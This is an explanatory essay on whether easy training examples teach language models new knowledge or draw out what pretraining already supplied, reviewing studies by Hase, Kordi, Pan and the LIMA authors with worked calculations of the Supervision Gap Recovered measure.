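# Whether easy training data teaches language models or draws out what they already know

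## The question and what each answer predicts

Easy-to-hard generalization is a language model's performance on hard questions after training or prompting with only easy ones. Language models tend to be good at it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models shown school-level science questions answered college-level ones nearly as well as models shown college-level questions. The reason is less clear. The easy examples may teach the model knowledge or skills that carry over to harder questions. Or the model may have already learned what it needs from its earlier training on text, and the examples only get it to use what it learned, which is called elicitation.

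### Pretraining, prompting, fine-tuning and probes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers set the weights. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through the network and adjust the weights until it predicts that content well. The result is a base model, which continues text. Developers have not yet tuned it to answer questions, so after an exam question it may produce the answer or another question, since exam papers contain both. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights afterwards, including supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on specific examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs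 and penalises bad ones.

People can also steer a model through its prompt, without changing its weights. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt gives an instruction but no solved examples. Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, adds some solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which set out these terms for the model GPT-3, typically used a few dozen examples, while Hase and colleagues used eight or ten.

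A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. To answer a multiple-choice question, Hase and colleagues paired the question with each option, used the probe to score the activations for each pair, and chose the option with the highest score. A probe can therefore pick the right answer even when the model's own output is wrong.

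Few-shot prompting, fine-tuning and probing all supervise a model with labeled questions. The zero-shot score is the baseline, and the gain over it needs explaining.

### Why easy questions matter

People can label easy questions reliably, but often can't label hard ones reliably. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts are about 90% accurate on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and at most 72% accurate on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Careful vetting does not remove the problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical problem takes a researcher several hours. The June 2026 update still addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

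Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models on tasks whose outputs humans cannot reliably judge. If training on easy labels gives most of the improvement that hard labels would, the problem shrinks, because people could label the tasks they understand and rely on the model to generalize to the rest. How far to rely on this depends on why easy labels help. If they teach the model something new, the benefit may run out as questions become less like the training examples. Elicitation is instead limited by what the model learned in pretraining.

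### Three readings of the gain

If easy training data teaches the model, the examples add knowledge or skill that it can also use on harder items. This is more plausible for skills than for facts. A model that learned to carry from two-digit sums could apply the same procedure to six-digit sums. But ten third-grade science questions contain no college physics, so a model that answers college physics questions correctly afterwards must have learned the physics elsewhere.

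On the format reading, the examples only show what kind of output the task requires, such as one letter out of four or a number at the end of some working. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later tuning selects formats. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this hypothesis as a dominant perspective on fine-tuning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contains an especially strong version, in which fine-tuning on a small set of examples "teaches the model to format its existing reasoning ability" and no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. Taken literally, that last claim is true by definition, because one can't elicit what isn't there. The assumption behind it, that post-training only elicits existing capabilities,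 needs evidence.

On the truth-seeking reading, the examples make the model give the answer it represents as true, at every level of difficulty. Hase and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation of their result. They propose that models internally represent whether a statement is true, that these representations work the same way across subjects and difficulty levels, and that a few correct answers are enough to make the model rely on them. They reject the view that their models merely learned the task format.

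The format reading and the truth-seeking reading are both about elicitation, since neither has the model learning any physics from the examples. They differ over how the model chooses an answer once it knows the format. Pretraining rewards predicting text, and people write many false things. If a multiple-choice question asks why summer is warmer than winter, a model may have stored both the correct explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the popular mistake that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. Knowing the format perfectly does not determine which one it gives. If the format reading is right, the model gives its default prediction, which on some questions is the popular mistake. If the truth-seeking reading is right, the examples also change which answer the model chooses, and it picks the tilt because it represents that option as true.

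This difference is large for questions that nobody can check. If training made the model seek the truth, the supervisor would get its best judgment, but if training changed only the format, the supervisor would get a well-formed answer that might only be what people usually write.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a test has hard questions with four options each, and a model knows the answers to 60% of them. It guesses on the other 40% and gets a quarter of those right, so when it attempts the task it scores 60 + 40/4 = 70%.

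Now suppose that in zero-shot prompting the model attempts the task on only half the questions. On the other half it continues the text in some other way, and its choice among the options is random. It scores 70% on the first half and 25% on the second, or 47.5% overall. If a few easy examples make it attempt every question, its score rises to 70%, a gain of 22.5 points without learning any new facts.

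The gain from teaching looks smaller. If training also raised the share of known answers from 60% to 70%, the score would rise another 7.5 points, to 70 + 30/4 = 77.5%.

Write *a* for the share of questions that the model attempts and *k* for the share of answers that it knows. The arithmetic then reduces to one line:

accuracy = 1/4 + 3/4 × *a* × *k*

Only the product of *a* and *k* affects the score, so a given score fits many combinations of the two. Truth-seeking adds another unknown, the share of known answers that the model gives, rather than a popular mistake, when it attempts the task. The table below gives four different causes for a partial gain from 47.5% to 56.5%. The truth-seeking case needs its own starting point, a model that attempts every question and loses points to popular mistakes.

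| Case | Attempts the task | Knows the answer | Gives the known answer when it attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, format unclear | 50% | 60% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Better format only | 70% | 60% | 100% | 56.5% |
| Teaching only | 50% | 84% | 100% | 56.5% |
| Some of each | 60% | 70% | 100% | 56.5% |
| Start, popular mistakes | 100% | 60% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| More truth-seeking only | 100% | 60% | 77.5% | 56.5% |

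Accuracy alone does not show which of these happened unless the researcher already knows that the model started with 60% of the answers. In that case, elicitation could not raise the expected score past 70%, so 77.5% would prove teaching. The zero-shot score is not enough to establish the 60%, because a model that attempts every question and knows just 30% of the answers also scores 47.5%. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about fine-tuning in general. A latent capability and an absent one can look identical in zero-shot behavior, and accuracy can rise with more data whether the training elicits or teaches.

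### What each reading predicts

The readings do disagree about how the gain should respond when an experimenter changes the examples.

| | Teaching | Format | Truth-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many examples does it take? | Many, and more when there are more separate things to learn | A handful, sometimes one | A handful |
| Must the labels be correct? | Yes | No, any label of the right kind will do | Mostly, because wrong labels point away from the truth |
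| Do gains continue with more data? | Yes, while there is more to learn | No, they stop once the format is clear | No, they stop once the model reliably gives the answer it represents as true |
| Does the difficulty of the training items matter? | Yes, items close to the test in difficulty should help most | No | Little, if the labels are correct |
| What if pretraining never supplied the knowledge? | Accuracy can rise if the examples supply it | The model still guesses | The model still guesses |

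The row on the number of examples reflects the idea that drawing out a capability should take fewer examples than teaching it. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct responses, among them "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can already add only has to find out which kind of response the task wants, and one example is enough to show that. Teaching a task with many independent parts takes more examples. In another of their toy models, each example shows one concept at random, and a learner must see every concept at least once. With 100 concepts, that takes about 519 examples on average. The measurements fit at least the direction of this difference. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example can produce a large part of a model's best performance when the capability is already there, and that teaching takes orders of magnitude more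 information. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. None of this distinguishes the format explanation from the truth-seeking one, since both predict that a few examples are enough.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of few-shot prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first kind had correct labels. The second had random labels, so the examples showed the task and the possible answers but not which answer went with which input. The third consistently replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to work out the mapping from the examples. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples, but accuracy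 stayed roughly flat with more examples or larger models. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with both, and the largest models eventually did better than they did with random labels.

The part of the gain that survives wrong labels stops growing early, as the format reading predicts, while the part that needs correct pairs keeps growing. The growing part shouldn't be called new knowledge, though. Learning that "1" stands for a positive film review teaches a model little, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be mapping the pattern back onto concepts from pretraining. Conversely, a curve that flattens early doesn't rule out later learning. Donoway and colleagues describe tasks with both a format and a capability to learn, where the format produces a fast early improvement and the capability a slow later one, so an experiment that stops after ten examples would detect only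 the improvement from format.

If training only elicits what a model already knows, the difficulty of the training data should hardly matter. The evidence seems at first to point towards teaching instead. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and split each dataset into ten levels. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighboring levels and weakened as the gap grew, sometimes leaving models below their zero-shot score.

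It would be unfair, however, to count this squarely against elicitation. Kordi and colleagues started from models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, so the baseline probably already included most of the gain from format. A score below zero-shot also means that training did some damage, which none of the three readings covers. The study's difficulty levels measure what is hard for models, which the researchers found has little to do with what is hard for people. People may therefore be unable to label some items from the easiest level confidently, and the reason for interest in easy data is that people can label it.

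Facts the model never learned in pretraining should give the clearest test, because learning a format or learning to seek the truth can't supply missing facts. In practice, the boundary between known and unknown facts is unclear. The toy model either knows an answer or doesn't, but *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of medical terms and their identifier codes, treats knowledge as a matter of degree.

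Pretrained models store some facts too weakly to recall them reliably. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning fixed recall of these facts fastest. Strengthening a weak association is partly elicitation and partly teaching, and the toy calculation does not account for this mixed case.

Both readings can be true at once. Pan and colleagues argue that when the labels are correct, a model recognizes a familiar task and learns from the labels at the same time. The balance between the two varies with the task. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, scores on sentiment analysis rose steeply with model size. Scores rose much less on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), which is harder, and Pan and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on pretraining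 for that task. The balance should also vary with the model, since the same ten examples can teach one model a skill that another already had.

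## School-level examples and college-level questions

Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether a model needs hard examples to do well on hard questions. They prepared the same model with either easy or hard questions and their answers, then tested both versions only on hard questions. They also tested the model without any examples. The questions came from four datasets that people had already labeled.

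| Dataset | Type of question | Easy | Hard | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | US school science, four options | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 25% |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, four options | High school | College | 25% |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no trivia that requires combining facts | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 53.9% (always giving the commoner answer) |
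| GSM8k | Grade-school mathematics word problems, no options | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 0% |

They also tried other definitions of difficulty: an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the thinking skill a question requires (from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim), the length of the question and the length of the answer. Another definition counted a question as hard if four smaller models tended to give the correct answer a low probability. The definitions often disagreed about which questions were hard, but models did worse on the harder questions under almost all of them, so these each seem to capture a real aspect of difficulty.

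The main model was Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta with 70 billion weights, so examples should have had plenty left to elicit. The researchers supervised it in three ways. For few-shot prompting, they put ten solved examples in the prompt for ARC and MMLU and eight for GSM8k and StrategyQA, because adding more brought diminishing returns. They also trained a probe on 160 questions, and they fine-tuned the model on 160 questions with QLoRA, a low-memory method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The fine-tuning took only about 12 updates. For GSM8k, and for most of the work on StrategyQA, the examples included written reasoning before the answer. The researchers repeated everything with five random draws of examples.

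The scoring method matters for the format interpretation. On ARC and MMLU, the researchers computed the probability that the model gave to the text of each option as the continuation of "Answer:", and counted the most probable option as its answer. Because the model didn't write a reply, it couldn't lose points by rambling or by replying with another question. But it could still lose points because a phrase's probability depends on how common the phrase is as well as on whether it answers the question. Solved examples show that the text after "Answer:" repeats the correct option, and this may be a large part of what they contribute.

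### Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues summarize each comparison in one number, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is the accuracy after easy examples, "Hard" is the accuracy after hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot accuracy. SGR is 0% if easy examples don't change the zero-shot accuracy, and 100% if they raise it as much as hard examples do. It is negative if easy examples lower accuracy, and above 100% if they raise it more than hard examples do.

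In slides on the work, Hase and colleagues give an example in which the model scores 83.1% on hard questions zero-shot, 89.7% after easy examples and 89.9% after hard ones. These are ARC figures, and they give

SGR = (89.7 − 83.1) / (89.9 − 83.1) = 6.6 / 6.8 = 97%.

With few-shot prompting, SGR ranged from roughly 70% to 100% on all four datasets. On MMLU it was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

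The formula is easier to interpret after a small rearrangement:

SGR = 1 − (Hard − Easy) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The fraction on the right compares the benefit of using hard examples instead of easy ones with the benefit of using hard examples instead of none. A high SGR therefore means that having examples matters much more than how hard they are, as both the format reading and the truth-seeking reading predict. Teaching could also produce a high SGR if easy and hard questions need the same new skill, so a high SGR alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

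SGR also depends heavily on the zero-shot score. Suppose a model scores 55% on hard problems after hard examples and 45% after easy ones. If its zero-shot score is 5%, SGR is 40/50 = 80%. If a clearer zero-shot prompt raised that score to 35%, SGR would drop to 10/20 = 50%, even though the model would still score 45% after easy examples.

### The zero-shot baselines

The table below gives Llama-2-70b's accuracy on questions of all difficulties, with randomly chosen examples.

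| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot (8 or 10 examples) | Probe (160) | QLoRA (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| StrategyQA, no written reasoning | 62.4% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| GSM8k, written reasoning | 4.8% | 56.2% | not tried | 52.6% |

On the first three datasets, the examples add 6 to 9 points to a score that was already well above chance. Ten examples in the prompt also do better than 160 examples used for fine-tuning or for a probe. The methods differ too much for this to be a clean test of how many examples a model needs, but the result would be odd if the examples were teaching science, since 160 questions contain far more science than ten.

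On GSM8k, by contrast, eight examples raise accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. With a gain this large, GSM8k is where we would most expect the examples to be teaching the model something new.

A prompt of eight easy GSM8k problems contains only 16 to 24 steps of arithmetic, too few to teach a model multiplication, let alone how to turn a story into a calculation. Hase and colleagues show a model solving an eight-step problem after seeing examples with only two or three steps. In the problem, John's work is 30 miles away, and he hires a driver to take him there and back, five days a week for 50 weeks, at $2 a mile plus a monthly bonus of $150. The model works out 250 trips at $120 each, adds $1,800 in bonuses and correctly answers $31,800. It must have been able to multiply 250 by 120 before it saw the prompt.

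The examples may still have supplied a useful procedure, writing down one calculation at a time and then stating the answer clearly. That procedure works for eight steps as well as for three, so it would carry over from easy problems to hard ones. Whether it counts as a new skill depends partly on how the term is defined. The pretraining data probably contained a great many worked solutions, and the examples prompted the model to write one.

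The zero-shot prompt conveyed that poorly to the model. It began with a blank template, with literal placeholders such as "[step one]" and "[answer here]" in place of a question, its solution and its answer. It then gave the words "Now you try!", the real problem, and the number 1 to start the list of steps. A person would understand that the brackets need filling in, but a base model could reasonably continue a page of placeholders with another placeholder. The model might also solve the problem without stating the answer in the form required for scoring. The score of 4.8% doesn't distinguish these failures from an inability to do the mathematics.

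The StrategyQA results are another reason to suspect that the prompt was the problem. When the prompt contained solved examples, written reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.9%. Without solved examples, a step-by-step prompt did worse than comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model could evidently benefit from reasoning on these questions, but it didn't with the zero-shot prompt.

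Most of the 51 points therefore probably reflect how badly the zero-shot prompt worked. This doesn't undermine the comparison between easy and hard examples, since neither condition used the template. But it inflates SGR on GSM8k, for the reason in the calculation above, and makes supervision look much more powerful there than it probably was.

### How precise the estimates are

The range of 70% to 100% describes the best estimates, some of which are very uncertain. Hase and colleagues computed 95% intervals by resampling both the test questions and the random draws of examples 100,000 times.

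| Dataset and definition of difficulty | SGR on hard questions | Number of hard questions | SGR on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1,588 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
| ARC, expert rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| ARC, thinking skill | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 1,588 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| MMLU-STEM-5, high school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 603 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA, number of facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 427 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
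| GSM8k, number of steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 333 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

The interval for college questions in MMLU runs from 38% to 156%. On StrategyQA it runs from −21% to 165%, so easy examples could do harm or could be much better than hard ones. The intervals are wide because SGR divides one small difference by another. The gain from examples on MMLU as a whole is 8.5 points, while the standard error of a single accuracy measured on 603 questions is about 2 points.

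The paper reports the results on hard questions as statistically significant, but its appendix gives a *p*-value of 0.0788 for both MMLU and StrategyQA, above the usual threshold of 0.05. These *p*-values also test only whether SGR differs from zero, meaning whether easy examples help at all. To show that easy examples are nearly as good as hard ones, the whole interval for SGR should lie near 100%. On hard questions, only ARC comes close to this, under two of its three definitions of difficulty.

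ARC is also the dataset that matters least for supervising models on questions people can't answer. Most adults could provide supervision on its hard questions, which are for eighth-graders, and the model answered 83% of them correctly without any examples. The estimates for all questions are more precise than those for hard questions alone, but they include easy questions.

The best estimates follow a pattern, though the wide intervals make it tentative. SGR is near 100% on ARC and MMLU, which mostly test knowledge of science, and between 70% and 80% on StrategyQA and GSM8k, which require several steps of reasoning. On GSM8k, easy examples worked better than hard ones for easy and medium problems but worse for hard problems. Examples seem to have worked better when they were about as long as the test problem. These results are roughly what one would expect if examples can teach a procedure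 but can't supply missing facts. They also fit a version of elicitation in which the model imitates the length of the solutions in its prompt and stops too early on long problems.

Earlier studies discussed by Hase and colleagues had found that hard training data worked better. One of them found that BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy data. Hase and colleagues attribute the contrast to pretraining, since Llama-2-70b had already learned much more and a few easy examples could bring out what it needed. This supports elicitation, but pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Another of the earlier studies prompted GPT-3 models, which also had extensive pretraining, on StrategyQA and GSM8k and found that examples with more steps worked better. The best estimates for Llama-2-70b on the same two datasets also favor examples with more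 steps.

### Third-grade examples for college questions

The widest gap in difficulty that Hase and colleagues tested was between third-grade science and college science, mathematics and computing. They took the examples from ARC and the test questions from MMLU. With few-shot prompting, SGR was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

These drops are small when measured in accuracy. If examples improve accuracy on college questions by about 8.5 points, as they do on MMLU as a whole, then high-school examples add about 8.2 points, eighth-grade examples 6.3 and third-grade examples 4.8. The difference between eighth grade and third grade is about nine questions out of 603. The interval for MMLU is wide, so the decline could easily be smaller or larger than it looks. Hase and colleagues are suitably cautious, and write that performance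 "may begin to decline" when the gap is large.

If the decline is real, the simplest version of the format explanation can't account for it, because both datasets use the same template. Each question has four lettered options followed by "Answer:", and a third-grade question shows this as clearly as a college one.

Training on third-grade science examples still produces more than half of the gain on college-level questions, even though those examples can't have taught the model any college science. Teaching would explain why examples closer to college level help more, but it accounts for at most the part of the gain that is lost with third-grade examples.

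Even that part may have another cause, since the examples differed in more than difficulty. The ARC questions come from a different dataset, have their own style and cover school science, while the test also includes computer science and mathematics. A college problem about parallel processors would rarely follow a list of third-grade science questions, and a base model may predict the next answer less well because the document is unusual. Separating this effect from that of difficulty would require easy and hard examples with the same subject and style.

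Easy data may be the better choice even if its SGR is well below 100%. Hase and colleagues (2024) trained probes on between 10 and 320 questions and assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. When they assumed that hard labels contain twice as many mistakes, easy data was better on MMLU once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. They conclude in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought". This argument for using easy data holds whether the data teaches or elicits, as long as future questions resemble the ones in these datasets.

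### A control for format

Hase and colleagues reject the format reading on the basis of a further experiment. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice and 40 yes/no questions, all trivially simple. One question was what people use to wash dishes, with a broom, a shovel, soap and a hammer as the options. Another was whether the sky is green when it's sunny. They used these questions as the examples in prompts for MMLU and StrategyQA, without written reasoning, and compared them with prompts made of real easy and hard questions. They tested both Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B, another open model.

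The prompts all had the right format, but they didn't work equally well. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the best prompt beat the other prompts with examples by a statistically significant margin. Hard StrategyQA examples didn't help Llama-2-70b at all on hard StrategyQA questions. Hase and colleagues therefore conclude that format alone is not enough, and offer truth-seeking as a possible explanation.

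The experiment counts against the narrowest format reading, but it doesn't support the truth-seeking reading. The answers to the trivial questions are true (people do wash dishes with soap), so if a few correct answers are enough to make a model seek the truth at every level of difficulty, these should work as well as any others. The format reading makes the same prediction, so the result is awkward for both.

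The elicitation explanation would be less awkward if "format" covered more than layout. Unlike questions about soap and the sky, a prompt full of physics questions shows that the document is a science exam and that the answers should come from textbooks rather than conversation. Giving the model this information is still elicitation, since it teaches the model no physics, but it depends on the content of the examples as well as their arrangement.

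The failure of the hard StrategyQA examples suggests a different qualification. These questions require four or five facts, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning here, so it probably couldn't work out many of the answers. To a model that can't, a prompt full of correct labels looks much like a prompt full of random ones. If so, an example can elicit true answers only when the model can already tell that the example's own answer is true. Easy examples would then have an advantage over hard ones besides being cheaper to label.

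SGR measures the share of the gain from hard examples that easy examples recover. If hard examples add nothing, the denominator is zero and SGR is undefined. The published estimate for StrategyQA avoids this problem because it comes from prompts with written reasoning.

The trivial prompts changed the subject, style and difficulty of the examples all at once, but not whether the answers were correct. A better control would use the same school questions in every prompt and change only whether the answers are correct. This change should matter if the examples lead the model to give true answers, but not if they only show it the format.

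### Test questions in the pretraining text

All four datasets were public before these models were trained, and much of the text used in pretraining comes from the internet. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether that text included the test questions. If it did, a model could answer a college question because it had memorized the answer. The researchers also suspect that Qwen-72B, another model they tested, was trained on StrategyQA questions with written reasoning.

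Memorized answers would make easy examples look especially good. A model that has memorized the answer to a college question can get it right without learning any college science from its examples. The examples only need to elicit the stored answer, and third-grade questions might do this nearly as well as college ones. Contamination would be an extreme case of latent knowledge, in which pretraining supplied the test answers themselves. The results would still support elicitation on these datasets, but they would be weak evidence of how a model does on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

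The same concern applies in a milder form even if no test question leaked, because pretraining text certainly includes college physics. In their slides, Hase and colleagues consider the objection that true generalization would mean answering questions about things missing from the training data. They reply that they wanted to elicit knowledge they suspected the model had, "not teach something new". That is a sensible aim for scalable oversight, where people hope a model knows things its supervisors don't, but it means they chose tasks on which elicitation was likely to work. They recommend repeating the experiments with private test sets or with questions written after pretraining ended.

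### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues think these results make generalization look easier than it is. They object that earlier work relied on people's opinions of what is hard and divided questions into only two or three groups.

Their own measure comes from item response theory, which the designers of school and university tests use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Here the students are language models. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each language model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is

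P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. For each dataset, the researchers collected the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and found the abilities and difficulties that best fit those answers. They also considered more complicated versions that accounted for factors such as guessing, but these gave strange results. For example, one version put questions that no model had answered correctly in the middle of the difficulty scale.

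When every language model answers every question, the Rasch model puts the questions in the same order as ranking them by the share of language models that got them wrong. Fitting it to a random quarter of the language models left the order almost unchanged. Newer language models not used in the ranking also did worse as the levels got harder.

Besides ARC and GSM8k, the researchers used MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (puzzles based on long stories). They fine-tuned seven models, each with 1 to 14 billion weights, on one of the ten levels at a time.

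Transfer was generally best between neighboring difficulty levels, most clearly on MMLU-Pro. After training on the easiest level there, Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the seven models, did well on nearby easy levels but much worse from about the middle of the scale upward. On BBH, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easier ones. On GSM8k, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models but almost absent for the Llama models. On ARC, training on any one level made almost no difference to performance on the others.

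### Whether weak transfer counts against elicitation

The result on ARC is the most useful for deciding between teaching and elicitation. Hase and colleagues found that ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy on ARC by about 6 points. Kordi and colleagues later trained models on all 117 questions in a level of ARC, with almost no effect. The obvious difference is that Llama-2-70b was a base model, while the later models were already tuned to follow instructions. If examples mainly show a model how to answer exam questions, they should help a base model a lot and a tuned one very little, and that is what happened. If ten examples had taught Llama-2-70b some science, 117 should have taught the later models at least a little.

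The comparison isn't perfect, because the two experiments used different models and training methods, but Kordi and colleagues obtained a similar result on a much harder dataset. They also tried an extended version of GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, with fewer than 55 questions per level, and saw no meaningful sign that the models had learned anything. They are probably right to attribute this to the small number of examples, which is also the reason to doubt that ten examples taught a base model very much.

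The models had little left to elicit, which explains why the training didn't help, but not why it sometimes pushed scores below zero-shot. One cause seems to be the style of the training answers. All the models got significantly worse when the researchers fine-tuned them on the solutions that come with MATH, so the researchers had to substitute correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. The original solutions were also correct, so the harm came from training the models to write in a style that wasn't their own. The researchers could replace a solution only if a model had solved the problem, and the models solved the fewest problems at the hardest levels. Those levels therefore probably kept more of the harmful solutions, which would make hard data look worse than it is.

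The training was also much heavier than in the earlier experiments. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights and went through each level five times. This took about 75 updates for a level of ARC and about 750 for a level of MMLU-Pro, whereas Hase and colleagues used 12 light updates. By the end, the models got 84% of their training questions right on average, so they had learned the training data. A model that has memorized a narrow set of questions can easily get worse at others.

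The way the levels were built may add to the harm from training on the hardest questions. The hardest level consists, by construction, of questions that most models get wrong, so training on it repeatedly trains a model against its first choice of answer, which is usually correct on easy questions. This could explain why training on the hardest BBH questions hurt performance on easy ones, although nobody has tested the explanation directly. A strong truth-seeking reading would predict no such harm, because the training labels were correct. The result is consistent with a weaker version, in which correct labels help only when the model can recognize them as correct.

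The mismatch between these levels and human difficulty also matters. Kordi and colleagues measured it by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Most correlations were below 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8k. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were somewhat easier for models.

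The two rankings can differ widely on individual questions. A third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest level of ARC, and large Llama and Qwen models got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river is in the easiest level. In the extended GPQA, a postgraduate question about depositing thin films with pulses of plasma is also in the easiest level, because models do well on it.

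A supervisor can label the question about the ball but probably not the one about thin films. Poor transfer between these levels therefore doesn't show that models transfer poorly from questions people can label to questions they can't.

But this can't fully explain the disagreement. Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based definition of difficulty, and SGR stayed high. They used four models rather than thousands, and compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30% rather than one tenth with another. Still, if ranking questions by how hard models find them were enough to eliminate transfer, SGR should have dropped at least somewhat. The models' starting point and the amount of training seem more likely to explain the difference.

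The experiments also measure success differently. Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with its zero-shot score and leave out cases where the training and test questions come from the same level, so there is no "Hard" score to put into the formula for SGR. A model trained on the easiest level may gain nothing on the hardest, but if training on other hard questions would also have gained little, the easy data did little worse. Transfer from neighboring levels gives some idea of what was possible, and it was often better, so the effect of difficulty is probably real.

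The strongest evidence for that effect comes from MMLU-Pro, where each level had about 1,200 questions and the models still improved on nearby levels. Tuned models had presumably learned the format already, so some of this improvement may come from teaching. What they learned may have been about subject matter rather than difficulty. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and BBH is a collection of separate tasks. If the easy levels consist mostly of some subjects or tasks and the hard levels mostly of others, a model trained on the easiest level has had little practice with the material in the hardest. Training on easy questions from every subject would show whether difficulty or subject matter limits the transfer.

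## A thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Chat assistants raise the same question as exam questions, on a larger scale. Developers have tuned assistants on tens of thousands or even millions of examples, and it isn't obvious how much of their ability comes from that tuning and how much the base model already had. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Alignment here means the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, and their hypothesis is that it mainly teaches the model which of the formats it has already seen to use with people.

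The hypothesis matters for easy supervision because it implies that the examples needn't be hard or numerous. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a small number is enough.

### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

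They then gave LIMA and five other assistants 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response to each prompt with another assistant's and chose the better one or called it a tie. LIMA won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. These were the versions available in April 2023. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

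The fifth assistant, Alpaca 65B, is the best test of the hypothesis because it started from the same base model as LIMA. It was trained on 52,000 examples, but people still tended to prefer LIMA. In a separate test with a 7-billion-weight model, increasing the number of training examples up to sixteenfold did not improve the helpfulness scores ChatGPT gave the responses. Filtering the examples for quality raised the scores by half a point on a six-point scale.

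The result on conversation is more striking. None of the 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and in ten test conversations 15 of LIMA's 42 replies failed to do what the user asked. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data, only 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. It's unlikely that 30 examples could teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch. Pretraining text contains many conversations, so elicitation is a much better explanation than teaching.

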